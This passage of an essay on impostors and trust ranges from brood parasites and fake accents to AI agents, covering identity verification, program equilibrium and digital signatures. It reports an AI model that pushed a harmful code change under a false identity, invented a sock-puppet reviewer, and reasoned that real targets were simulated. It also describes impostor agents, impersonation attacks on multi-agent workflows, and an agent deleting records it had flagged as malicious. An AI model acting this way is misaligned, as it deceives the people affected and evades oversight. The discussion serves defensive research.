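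The same warblers that reject a slightly wrong egg will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. In 1993, Arnon Lotem suggested that this is because of how hosts learn. Hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch includes a cuckoo egg, the host learns to accept both kinds, which does limited damage. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest by the time the host could learn from it. A host that learned to recognise chicks from a parasitised first brood would accept only cuckoos and reject its own young for the rest of its life, so it does better to feed any chick in the nest. Some hosts do reject cuckoo chicks. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia, for example, desert many of those they hatch.

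A purchasing agent that learns to recognise honest sellers from its past deals has a milder form of this problem. If some of those sellers were impostors it never caught, it learns to treat their habits as signs of honesty.

### Caterpillars that smell of the colony

Ants recognise their nestmates and their young mainly by smell, and the caterpillars of some blue butterflies exploit this. The caterpillar feeds on a plant for a few weeks and then drops to the ground. A *Myrmica* ant carries it home and puts it among the ant larvae, where workers feed it for months, often at the expense of their own brood.

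In 1999, Toshiharu Akino and colleagues showed that, before meeting any ants, caterpillars of one such species, *Maculinea rebeli*, produce a mixture of surface chemicals resembling that of ant larvae. The mixture is closest to that of the ant species that usually adopts them. Once inside the colony, they pick up more of its chemicals and come to match its particular smell almost perfectly. The caterpillars therefore need only a fairly good imitation to get in. Similarly, a software impostor that gets into a company's message system with a rough imitation of a supplier can learn the company's jargon, order numbers and staff names there.

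For *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly* (2008), David Nash and colleagues compared sites in Denmark where a related butterfly, the Alcon blue, lives with two species of ant. Colonies were easier to exploit when the caterpillars' smell more closely matched that of the local ants. The smell of one host, *Myrmica rubra*, varied from place to place in a way that suggests it is evolving away from the butterfly's imitation. The other host showed no such pattern. Nash and colleagues think this is because its populations interbreed so widely that a local defence gets diluted before it can spread. The butterfly can then rely on this host when the first has evolved away from its imitation.

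Some impostors copy sounds as well as smells. Francesca Barbero and colleagues found in 2009 that *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars and pupae make sounds like those of a queen ant, which may be why workers treat them better than ordinary larvae. If an impostor had evolved to mimic both smell and sound, a colony that already checked newcomers' smell would gain little by also checking their sound.

### Liars who believe themselves

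Unlike caterpillars, people usually know when they are deceiving others, and this may give them away. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A conscious liar may look nervous or try too hard to seem calm, and has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. Someone who believes the false story has none of these problems. They are also likely to be punished less if the deception is discovered, because people punish honest mistakes less than lies.

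The main objection to the idea that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others is that liars show few signs of lying in the first place. If people can tell lies from truths only 54% of the time, as Bond and DePaulo found, a liar gains almost nothing by hiding the remaining signs and is worse off for acting on false beliefs. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that laboratory studies underestimate detection, because in most of them strangers tell lies that don't matter much, and the judges can't ask questions or come back the next day. They are right about the studies' limits, but that doesn't show that detection outside the laboratory is good enough to have shaped the mind.

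Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea more directly in 2019, in two experiments with 688 participants in total. After participants did a difficult task, half of them learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. This half privately rated their own performance higher than the other half did. The researchers also gave unreliable feedback, which raised some participants' confidence by chance and made them more persuasive. So people do seem to talk themselves into beliefs that help them persuade others. But overrating a test score is very different from sincerely promising to deliver goods that you will keep. Confidence may also persuade because listeners assume that confident people know something.

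### Who can hear a fake accent

Accents are useful for measuring how well people catch impostors, because an accent is a marker that takes years to learn, yet people still fake it. Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, used seven accents from Britain and Ireland, including received pronunciation, which people associate with the BBC and expensive schools.

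Volunteers recorded sentences in their own accent and then imitated other volunteers' accents, with two tries at each sentence. The researchers picked the most convincing imitations. Listeners heard clips about two seconds long, half of them genuine, and judged which were fake. Those who spoke one of the seven accents heard 12 clips in that accent. Everyone else heard one genuine and one fake clip of each accent.

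Listeners were right in 7,613 of 12,290 judgements, or 61.9%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports 62.44%, which doesn't match its own counts. Statistical models estimated the true rate at 62–73% for listeners who spoke one of the accents and 56–65% for those who didn't.

After newspapers covered the study, Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated it with volunteers worldwide. They collected 28,100 judgements from 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. The 1,852 listeners who spoke none of the accents performed close to chance, with a likely accuracy range of 50–57%, compared with 64–71% for native listeners.

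The average hides large differences. The table gives the range that probably contains the true rate for people judging their own accent, with the approximate number of listeners:

| Accent | 2024 | Listeners | 2025 | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast | 68–83% | 33 | 62–75% | 28 |
| Bristol | 50–75% | 13 | 52–78% | 4 |
| Dublin | 62–80% | 19 | 71–80% | 42 |
| Essex | 50–70% | 33 | 46–69% | 8 |
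| Glasgow | 66–85% | 49 | 71–81% | 34 |
| North-east England | 66–84% | 40 | 40–66% | 5 |
| Received pronunciation | 51–67% | 194 | 50–60% | 60 |

Goodman and colleagues think this pattern arose because people in threatened groups learn to listen for fake accents. People in Belfast, Glasgow and Dublin have long been in conflict with outsiders, especially from south-east England, so they had reason to care who really belonged. The Essex accent, by contrast, arrived recently with people moving out of London.

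Familiarity could explain part of the results. In the second study, people from Britain or Ireland who spoke none of the seven accents did slightly better than people elsewhere, as you'd expect if listeners improve with exposure. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because speakers of received pronunciation know their own accent well and still did little better than chance. People imitating this accent may have been more convincing, because everyone else in Britain hears it constantly too. Outsiders in the first study also seem to have found fake received pronunciation the hardest to spot and fake Belfast accents the easiest, although the ranges overlap.

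Goodman and Foley argue that the northern and Irish accents are not harder to fake, since speakers of received pronunciation did no better than the American listeners. I don't think that follows, because the Americans heard all seven accents, while the speakers of received pronunciation heard only their own.

The comparison can't separate differences between the listeners from differences between the accents they judged. A better test would play everyone the same clips of every accent, and measure how much each group has heard each accent and how much it cares about outsiders.

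The cultural explanation also rests on only seven accents, with very few listeners for most of them. Four listeners from Bristol and five from north-east England are too few to confirm or overturn it. Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow did well both times, and those results are the most reliable.

Native listeners are better at this than people are at catching lies, probably because they are testing for something narrow that they know in detail. They may still not be accurate enough to make checking worthwhile. In the purchasing agent's market, checking beats accepting everyone only above 69% accuracy. A judge who was right 67% of the time would score 47 points, compared with 50 for accepting everyone. At 76%, roughly the level in Dublin and Glasgow, the judge would score 59. Longer samples would probably help. Goodman and colleagues mention forthcoming work on asylum tests in which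 native Syrian listeners recognised genuine speakers about 90–100% of the time.

### A reviewer who didn't exist

In July 2026 an AI model invented people to vouch for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a security puzzle on a simulated network and access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst of 122 runs, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unconnected to the test. The model submitted a harmful change under a false identity and tried to get the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it.

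A student who had come across the project warned publicly that the change was malicious. According to Reuters reporting carried by Carrier Management (2026), the agent replied that the change was harmless. A second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, then agreed with the agent. Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the model's reasoning, which shows that the second comment was meant to look like independent feedback. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". The student told Reuters that the replies made him second-guess himself, but the maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

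The second account was useful because people give extra weight to witnesses who seem to have no stake. Suppose that genuine reviewers praise 90% of honest sellers and 10% of impostors. Praise then raises the odds that a seller is honest from 9:1 to 81:1. If half of all impostors write their own praise, 55% of impostors have some, and the odds rise only to about 15:1. For an order where an impostor would take 20 points, the purchasing agent needs odds of 20:1, so it should accept the seller at 81:1 and refuse at 15:1.

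The maintainer couldn't have solved this by trusting whoever wasn't involved, because the student was also a stranger who had turned up uninvited. The two could be told apart because somebody could check the claim itself. AISI reports that a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment built for the purpose.

The model's reasoning also resembles what von Hippel and Trivers described. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. This reasoning has a similar effect on an observer, since a monitor that looks for an intention to harm real people may find a mistaken belief instead, though nobody has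 shown that the reasoning exists because it helps the model deceive anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

The incident doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the usual safeguards and, in some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the puzzle had no permitted solution. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. When Anthropic replayed the situation, newer models began the same attack far less often (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026).

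### People disguised as agents

People also pose as AI agents. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was meant for only agents to post on while humans watched. Within days, the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way of checking whether an agent was an AI. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, joined by pretending to be an agent. MIT Technology Review reported that one of the most widely shared posts, which called for places where agents could talk without humans watching, was the work of a person.

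Moltbook's posts are therefore poor evidence of how AI agents behave among themselves. A buyer also can't use tests of a model's honesty to judge a seller's "agent" if a person is typing its messages, and that person can ask a chatbot to supply the right style.

### Games with a hidden impostor

Researchers can measure deception and detection together in games such as Werewolf, where a few players secretly work against the rest. Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a text version of a similar game, *Among Us*, to rate 18 language models separately on deceiving and on detecting deception. In the game, most players try to finish a set of tasks, while impostors kill them and lie about it when everyone meets to vote on whom to eject. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting.

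Simple programs that read a model's internal activity did far better than the players. They rated a deceptive statement as more suspicious than an honest one over 95% of the time. A buyer normally can't see the internal activity or written reasoning of a seller's agent.

Players of games like Werewolf know that somebody is lying, but a company's team of agents usually contains no impostor. A method that does well in these games could therefore do more harm than good in a company.

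### What a warning does to an honest team

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, measured that harm with teams of four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents playing chess. On each turn, a chess program offers four moves of different quality without revealing which is best. Each agent analyses one move, reads the others' analyses and recommends a move, and then the team votes. In some games, one agent is an impostor that argues for a bad move. The researchers improved the impostor's tactics over many rounds, keeping those that did the most damage and best avoided detection.

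They scored each game by the final position, in hundredths of a pawn. A single agent playing alone had a median score of 0. The table shows the medians for teams, with 20 games in each setting:

| | No impostor | Early impostor | Evolved impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | +198 | −116 | −284.5 |
| Agents warned that one of them may be an impostor | +46.5 | +72 | +145 |
| Separate detector shows agents its suspicions | +93 | not tested | +30.5 |
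| Warning and suspicions together | +33 | not tested | +31.5 |
| Separate detector silently removes suspects | not tested | not tested | +262 |

The warning helped a great deal when there was an impostor, but took away about three quarters of an honest team's advantage. Agents treated a possible impostor as a certain one and accused each other. Some concluded that they must be the impostor. The agents also wrote 57% more reasoning per turn, so suspicion took extra effort, much like inspection in Frank's model.

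Whether to warn a team therefore depends on how common impostors are. If we treat the medians as averages, which is only roughly right, a warning does more good than harm when more than 26% of games contain an evolved impostor. For early impostors, the threshold is 45%. Few companies would expect that many of their teams to be infiltrated.

The detector is a small language model that reads the discussion without joining it. Showing the agents its assessments worked badly, even when it correctly reported that nobody looked suspicious. Some agents took that report as proof that their teammates were good at chess. Among unwarned agents who had recommended the best move against the majority, 31% normally gave in at the vote, but 85% did after seeing that report.

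The team did best when the detector removed suspects without telling anyone. The detector expelled the impostor in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and expelled an honest agent only once in 20 games. Le Mercier and colleagues regard the team's result of +262 as virtually the same as the +198 of a team with no impostor. Losing a member did little damage, which fits their finding that replacing one agent with an honest but weak player made no significant difference.

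Permanent removal lets a fairly weak detector succeed, because it needs to catch the impostor only once per game. The detector flagged the impostor on about a third of its turns. Permanent removal also makes false alarms dangerous, because a single one expels an honest agent. If a detector wrongly flagged each honest agent on 1% of turns, it would expel a given honest agent from about a third of forty-move games.

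### How far the chess result carries

Le Mercier and colleagues say that their conclusions can't be directly generalised to other tasks. They tested one game, one model and one form of warning, and ran only 20 games per setting, so chance could have affected the scores a lot. For example, warned teams scored higher with an evolved impostor than with no impostor. They may have worked better once they had someone to blame, or the difference may be partly chance.

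The comparison also favours the detector. The agents couldn't remember earlier turns or expel anyone, so a warned team that caught an impostor had to start again on the next move, while the detector's decisions lasted for the rest of the game. The same agent was also the impostor throughout each game with expulsion, whereas the role changed every turn in the other games. A fairer test of self-policing would let warned agents keep notes and vote to remove a member. It would also run the silent detector on honest teams, where false alarms would do the most harm, though these would probably be rare because the detector nearly always gave honest teams a clean report.

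The broader finding that suspicion harms a team with no impostors is more likely to apply in other settings than the specific numbers are. It is consistent with the arithmetic of false alarms and with models' tendency to give up correct answers under pressure from their peers.

Detectors need to keep adapting as impostors change tactics. A simple program that looked at pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 on early impostors but 0.02 on later ones that had evolved to avoid it. Le Mercier and colleagues trained their own detector to adjust to a new tactic from 20 labelled examples, and this improved its performance on 43 of 62 tactics. Somebody still has to catch those first examples. Expelling an impostor also achieves little if it can rejoin under another name, a problem that calls for cryptographic identity rather than a better detector.

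## Verifying who a software agent is and what it will do

Software agents can identify each other in ways that animals can't. They can perform a long handshake without error, read each other's code before they deal, and sign messages with signatures that nobody else can forge. The purchasing agent needs to know who sent an offer, which program made it and whether that program will deliver. These methods provide evidence on different points, and it is easy to mistake good evidence on one for evidence on another.

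### Secret signals among defectors

In the 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, the economist Arthur Robson described how a secret handshake can help a population move from one stable outcome to a more rewarding one. Suppose that two agents get 2 points each if both use a new data format, 1 each if both use the old one, and 0 if their formats differ. When everyone uses the old format, an agent that switches alone gets nothing. But a mutant agent could send a signal that ordinary agents don't send, and use the new format only when its partner sends the signal too. It then gets 1 point with ordinary agents, the same as they get with each other, and 2 with other mutants, so the mutants spread.

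Nobody has a reason to fake the signal in this game, because an agent that sends it and then uses the old format gets 0 with a mutant instead of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, faking it pays. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) adapts Robson's argument to a signal that costs a little to send. With the payoffs used earlier and a signal that costs 0.1, the population goes round in a circle:

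1. Everyone defects and gets 0.
2. A few cooperators arrive that send the signal and help only those who send it too. If they make up a share x of the population, they average 2x − 0.1, which is above 0 once x exceeds 5%.
3. Defectors arrive that send the signal and help nobody. They get 3 points from each cooperator they meet, so they replace the cooperators.
4. The signal no longer attracts any help but still costs 0.1. Defectors that don't send it do better, and the population is back where it started.

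Cooperators may be unable to spread in the first place. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) summarises later objections to Robson's argument. The existing population may already use every available signal, leaving cooperators without a secret one, or it may react to an unfamiliar signal in a way that makes the cooperators worse off.

A more costly signal isn't necessarily more secure. In the simulations of *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), no signal stayed secure for long, and the population kept moving to new ones. How common a signal became depended more on its net benefit to the sender than on its cost. A handshake, like a green beard, identifies cooperators only until someone gives the signal without cooperating.

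### The 2004 tournament

A computer tournament in 2004 showed how much programs can gain from a handshake before others copy it. The tournament recreated the contests in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had made tit-for-tat famous two decades earlier. Each program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a defector that met a cooperator got 5 and left the cooperator with 0. Unlike in Axelrod's contests, people could enter more than one program. The programs could not communicate outside the game, so the University of Southampton (2004) had its entries recognise each other by a handshake, which was a set sequence of opening moves.

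Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe the winning design in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Each team had a leader and many helpers. Helpers cooperated with each other, defected constantly against outsiders, and let their leader defect against them for the whole game. In a 200-round game, a leader gets nearly 1,000 points from a helper. Two outsiders that cooperate throughout get 600 each, and an outsider that meets a helper gets only about 200.

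Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduce the results for the league with the original rules, in which their own program came fifth:

| Place | Entrant | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Southampton | StarSN | 117,057 |
| 2 | Southampton | StarS | 110,611 |
| 3 | Southampton | StarSL | 110,511 |
| 4 | Standard comparison program | GRIM | 100,611 |
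| 5 | Kienreich | OTFT | 100,604 |

The winner scored 16% more than the best program from outside Southampton. Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28, or 112 of the 223 programs, although Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts Southampton's entries at 60. Grossman also reports that many programs at the bottom of the table were Southampton entries that had sacrificed their own scores. Rogers and colleagues name as the winner a team leader that played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its advantage came from its helpers. Far fewer helpers would have been enough. In later simulations with 18 outside programs, where one move in ten went wrong, a team of two won 48% of tournaments and a team of five won 96%.

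If one move in ten goes wrong, a five-move handshake arrives intact only 59% of the time. For the 2005 tournament, Rogers and colleagues borrowed an error-correcting code from telecommunications. It spreads five moves' worth of information over 15 moves, so that a partner can recognise the handshake even if three of them are wrong. At the same error rate, no more than three go wrong about 94% of the time. An opponent that moved at random would pass as a teammate less than 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the five-move handshake. Agents that exchange ordinary digital messages rarely have this problem, because their messages almost always arrive exactly as sent.

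### What happens when someone copies the handshake

An outsider that learned the leader's sequence could have exploited every helper. Rogers and colleagues therefore gave leaders and helpers different sequences, so an outsider that met a helper saw only the helper's sequence. Each helper also monitored the later moves of any supposed fellow helper, and started defecting if the other program defected. The tournament rules also protected them, because each pair of programs met only once, which left an outsider little chance to learn a sequence and use it.

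Slany and Kienreich, who also entered teams with a leader and helpers, worried that an outsider might take over their helpers. To prevent this, they made leader and helper repeat the handshake during the game, at intervals that the leader kept changing. In 2005 they noticed what looked like an accidental takeover. In a league for single entries, two low-scoring programs suddenly let both the eventual winner and Slany and Kienreich's own program defect against them repeatedly. Both programs that benefited were designed to repair broken cooperation, and while trying to do so they had apparently played someone's trigger sequence by accident.

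The tournament's organisers also had trouble establishing who was behind an entry. Slany and Kienreich submitted a leader with 11,110 numbered clones, and the organisers accepted one of the clones. They entered another secretly cooperating team under the name of an invented person, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. Anyone who limits entries per person, or sellers per company, has to check applicants' identities.

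Southampton's handshake worked because it was secret and each opponent saw it only once. In the purchasing agent's market, an impostor could start a deal with an honest seller, record the seller's handshake and replay it to a thousand buyers. A handshake can prevent this only if a recording of it won't work the next time.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can verify each other without a secret if they can read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before it chooses. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

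The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies get 2 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets 0 at best, so neither player can gain by switching, even though the game is played only once. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it back to papers by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s.

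Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out how fragile this is. Suppose somebody adds a comment, such as the date, to one of the copies. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, so the two programs still follow the same rule. But each program compares the other's text with its own, finds a difference and defects, so both get 0.

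Barasz and colleagues replaced text comparison with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. A comment in the code doesn't change what a program does, so it shouldn't prevent such a proof.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, because each seems to be waiting for the other to commit. Critch has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and reports that all of them got it wrong at first. The result follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He proved that if a formal system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

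Let Plain be a FairBot and Dated be the same program with a comment added. Let A be the statement "Plain cooperates with Dated", and B the statement "Dated cooperates with Plain". The argument runs as follows:

1. Plain cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
2. Dated cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half separately. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
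4. Step 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as X. The system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Both programs find proofs and cooperate.

Each program can tell what the other does without running it. If each had to run the other to find out, neither would ever finish, because each run would start another.

A real computer can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and two FairBots with such a limit cooperate if it is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

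Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its logic is sound, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate. FairBot does help programs that help everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot also demands a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector. Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, it takes advantage of unconditional generosity. The table shows what each program does:

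| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copy with one comment added | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

Practical attempts at reading code have gone less well. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have revived the idea. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them, so two strategies with similar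 conditions can cooperate even if they are worded differently. But the model's interpretation is a judgement rather than a proof, and a player could word a strategy to mislead it.

### Cooperating with whoever is similar enough

Agents may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give each program only one number, the difference between the two programs plus random noise. In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The difference between the programs is the gap between their thresholds, and the noise can be anything from 0 to 1.

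If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the number never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate and get 2 points each. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more. The gap is now 0.1, so its program cooperates only when the noise is 0.8 or less, which is 80% of the time. The other program still has a threshold of 1 and cooperates 90% of the time. The first player now gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 points. It gains 0.2 by helping less often but loses 0.3 because it looks less similar.

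The pair that differs by one comment would have no trouble here, since both programs have the same threshold. But someone has to supply the number honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a mediator, or evidence that both agents come from the same code base.

The number also has to reflect how the agents make the specific decision being considered. An impostor might run on the same model as an honest seller, with one extra instruction to keep the money. The two would look nearly identical on most measures.

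Cooperation of this kind isn't automatic either. When Oesterheld and colleagues randomly initialised two neural networks and trained each to best respond to the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents did better, but still cooperated only partially.

### Why trained networks resist such proofs

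FairBot's rule is only a few lines long, so a proof about its behaviour can start from those lines. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no single one determines whether it keeps a promise. Size is also an obstacle. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if two networks read each other in full, at least one must take in a network as large as itself. Most successful networks are far larger than their inputs, and the researchers knew of none that had learned to handle an input as large as itself.

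In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that no method can predict for every agent whether it will stay within its permissions. For example, an agent could be instructed to simulate another program and delete everything on the computer if that program ever finishes. A checker that could always tell whether an agent is safe could therefore also tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

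The argument rules out a checker that works for every conceivable agent, but not proofs about particular agents, such as FairBot, or about an agent limited to a short list of harmless actions. For a seller's agent, practical obstacles matter more. Nobody knows how to express "this agent will deliver" as a statement about a model's numbers, and delivery also depends on the agent's instructions and on what is in the warehouse.

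Program equilibrium also assumes that each program receives the other's true code, but an impostor could show the purchasing agent a trustworthy program and run a different one. Some processors can produce a signed report of the program they have loaded. If the purchasing agent trusts the processor's manufacturer, it could compare this report with the code it has examined.

### How a signature works

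A digital signature relies on two matching keys, which are large numbers. A seller's agent would sign an invoice like this:

1. It creates the keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. It runs the invoice through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a single number. Changing one digit of the invoice almost certainly changes that number.
3. It combines the number with the private key to make the signature, and sends it with the invoice.
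4. The purchasing agent hashes the invoice it has received, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits the result.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows why this works. The public key is 3, the private key is 7, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. If the invoice hashes to 4, the signature is 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The purchasing agent calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the agent accepts the invoice. If an impostor has changed the bank account and the invoice now hashes to 5, the check fails because 4 no longer matches the hash. To forge a signature, the impostor would need the private key, which anyone can work out here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no existing computer can split in a reasonable time.

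An impostor could still record a signed message and send it again. To prevent this, the purchasing agent can start each exchange with a new random number that the seller must include in its signed reply. A recording of an earlier exchange would contain the wrong number, so the exchange doesn't need to be secret.

The purchasing agent also has to be sure whose public key it is using, since an impostor can create keys and attach a well-known company's name to them. The agent can get the key from the company in advance, or rely on a certificate, in which an organisation it trusts has signed the company's name and key together.

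Suppose that six of the ten impostors in the market pose as established suppliers and the other four trade under their own names. If the purchasing agent refuses every offer without a valid signature, it turns away the six and scores 90 − 16 = 74 points, compared with 50 if it accepts everyone. The other four still get through because they can sign their messages as validly as honest sellers can. The rule also turns away honest sellers that have no keys, and if there are 24 of them, the benefit disappears.

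Two signatures don't prove there are two signers. The AI model that invented a German engineer to vouch for its code could also have created a signing key for the engineer.

### Agents that take identity on trust

Many systems of language-model agents make no such checks. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a workflow of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers and a reviewer. The workflow identified each agent only by its place in the sequence, so it accepted whatever answered on a researcher's turn as the researcher. This is especially risky when a call fails and the system retries, because it doesn't check that the same agent answers the second time.

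When Bappy and colleagues replaced agents in a workflow with impostors, later agents accepted the impostors' false content and passed it on in 76–78% of runs. The result was nearly the same whether the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. Reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content, which limited the damage to the final answers, but the workflow recovered in at most 22% of cases after a successful substitution.

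Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the workflow's design, not the model. The similar results across models fit this, but they used the same workflow throughout and didn't test a version with signatures. Signatures should stop an impostor that lacks the right key from taking an agent's place. They wouldn't stop the genuine researcher agent from passing on false instructions it had found on a web page, another attack that succeeded in the study.

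*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, tests a cruder kind of impersonation, in which a harmful request includes a false claim of authority, for example that it comes from the administrator. Agents in teams organised in three different ways carried out the request in 78%, 80% and 82% of cases on average.

The ten models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may be more careful. These figures may also overstate the effect of the false claim, since the agents often obeyed openly harmful requests. One agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them anyway.

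A signature from the administrator would show whether such a request was genuine, but ordinary software should check the signature before the message reaches the model. A model that sees only text might believe a false claim that the signature is valid.

### A scheme for agent identity

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) combines existing techniques into a proposal for agents that deal with each other over a network. Each agent has a unique identifier, which a shared registry links to the agent's public keys. The agent also carries credentials, which are signed statements about what it may do.

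Suppose the company sends its purchasing agent to buy paper. The company issues a credential that allows the agent to order office supplies, up to a certain amount, until the end of the day. A seller's agent looks up the purchasing agent in the registry, checks the signature on the credential and makes sure nobody has revoked it. Each agent then proves to the other that it holds its own private key, whereas on most websites only the site has to do this.

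If the order passes through other agents on its way to the warehouse, the purchasing agent's signature travels with it, so the warehouse can detect any change to the quantity. The message needs a strict format because an agent that reads an order and writes it out again may alter its spacing, which changes the hash and makes a genuine signature fail verification.

The short-lived credential is probably the most useful part for the company, because it limits the damage if someone takes control of the agent. Budzyn and colleagues also prepare for future quantum computers, which could break today's signatures. One replacement needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature instead of 64, which is a burden for small devices.

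Budzyn and colleagues haven't tested the scheme as a whole. Its registry runs on a blockchain, which takes a little time to record changes, so a revoked agent might still connect in the meantime. A company with a few dozen suppliers could probably use an ordinary list of keys and certificates instead. An optional proof lets others check that an agent's work satisfies a stated policy without seeing the work. But as Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge, an invented or malicious result can still pass if it meets the policy's formal conditions.

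### A trusted agent can change

A valid signature therefore leaves much of what the purchasing agent needs to find out unanswered:

| Claim | Best available evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This seller sent the offer | A signature that matches the seller's public key | Someone has stolen the key, or the seller is dishonest under its own name |
| The seller's agent runs this program | A signed report from the processor | The program receives harmful instructions |
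| The agent will deliver | Its record, a deposit and limits on its permissions | It behaves well until a large order arrives |

Signatures do make the evidence in the last row more useful, because they show that a record or deposit belongs to the seller making the offer.

An agent can also change after a company has approved it. Budzyn and colleagues describe a "rug pull", in which an attacker offers a useful agent, waits until customers trust it, and then updates it to abuse the access they have given it. Its messages carry valid signatures before and after the update. A company can defend itself by approving one version, recording the hash of its code, and refusing any other version until someone has examined it. If the agent relies on a language model that another company hosts, the model can change while the agent's code stays the same, so the approval has to cover the model too.

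An agent may act differently tomorrow even if its code and model stay the same, because its behaviour depends on what it reads. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email. It may use that permission to summarise meeting notes, or a malicious message may lead it to collect password-reset links under the same identity and permissions.

Shi and colleagues propose checking each action as it comes up. The system would compare its current trust in the agent's information and plans with the harm the action could do, and ask a person when the margin is narrow. This resembles Coleman's rule, applied to every action instead of once per partner. It doesn't answer James's question of where the estimate of trust comes from. Even if every signature is valid, a seller the purchasing agent can trust with an ordinary order may be too risky for a much larger one.

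## Keeping alliances between AI agents from harming outsiders

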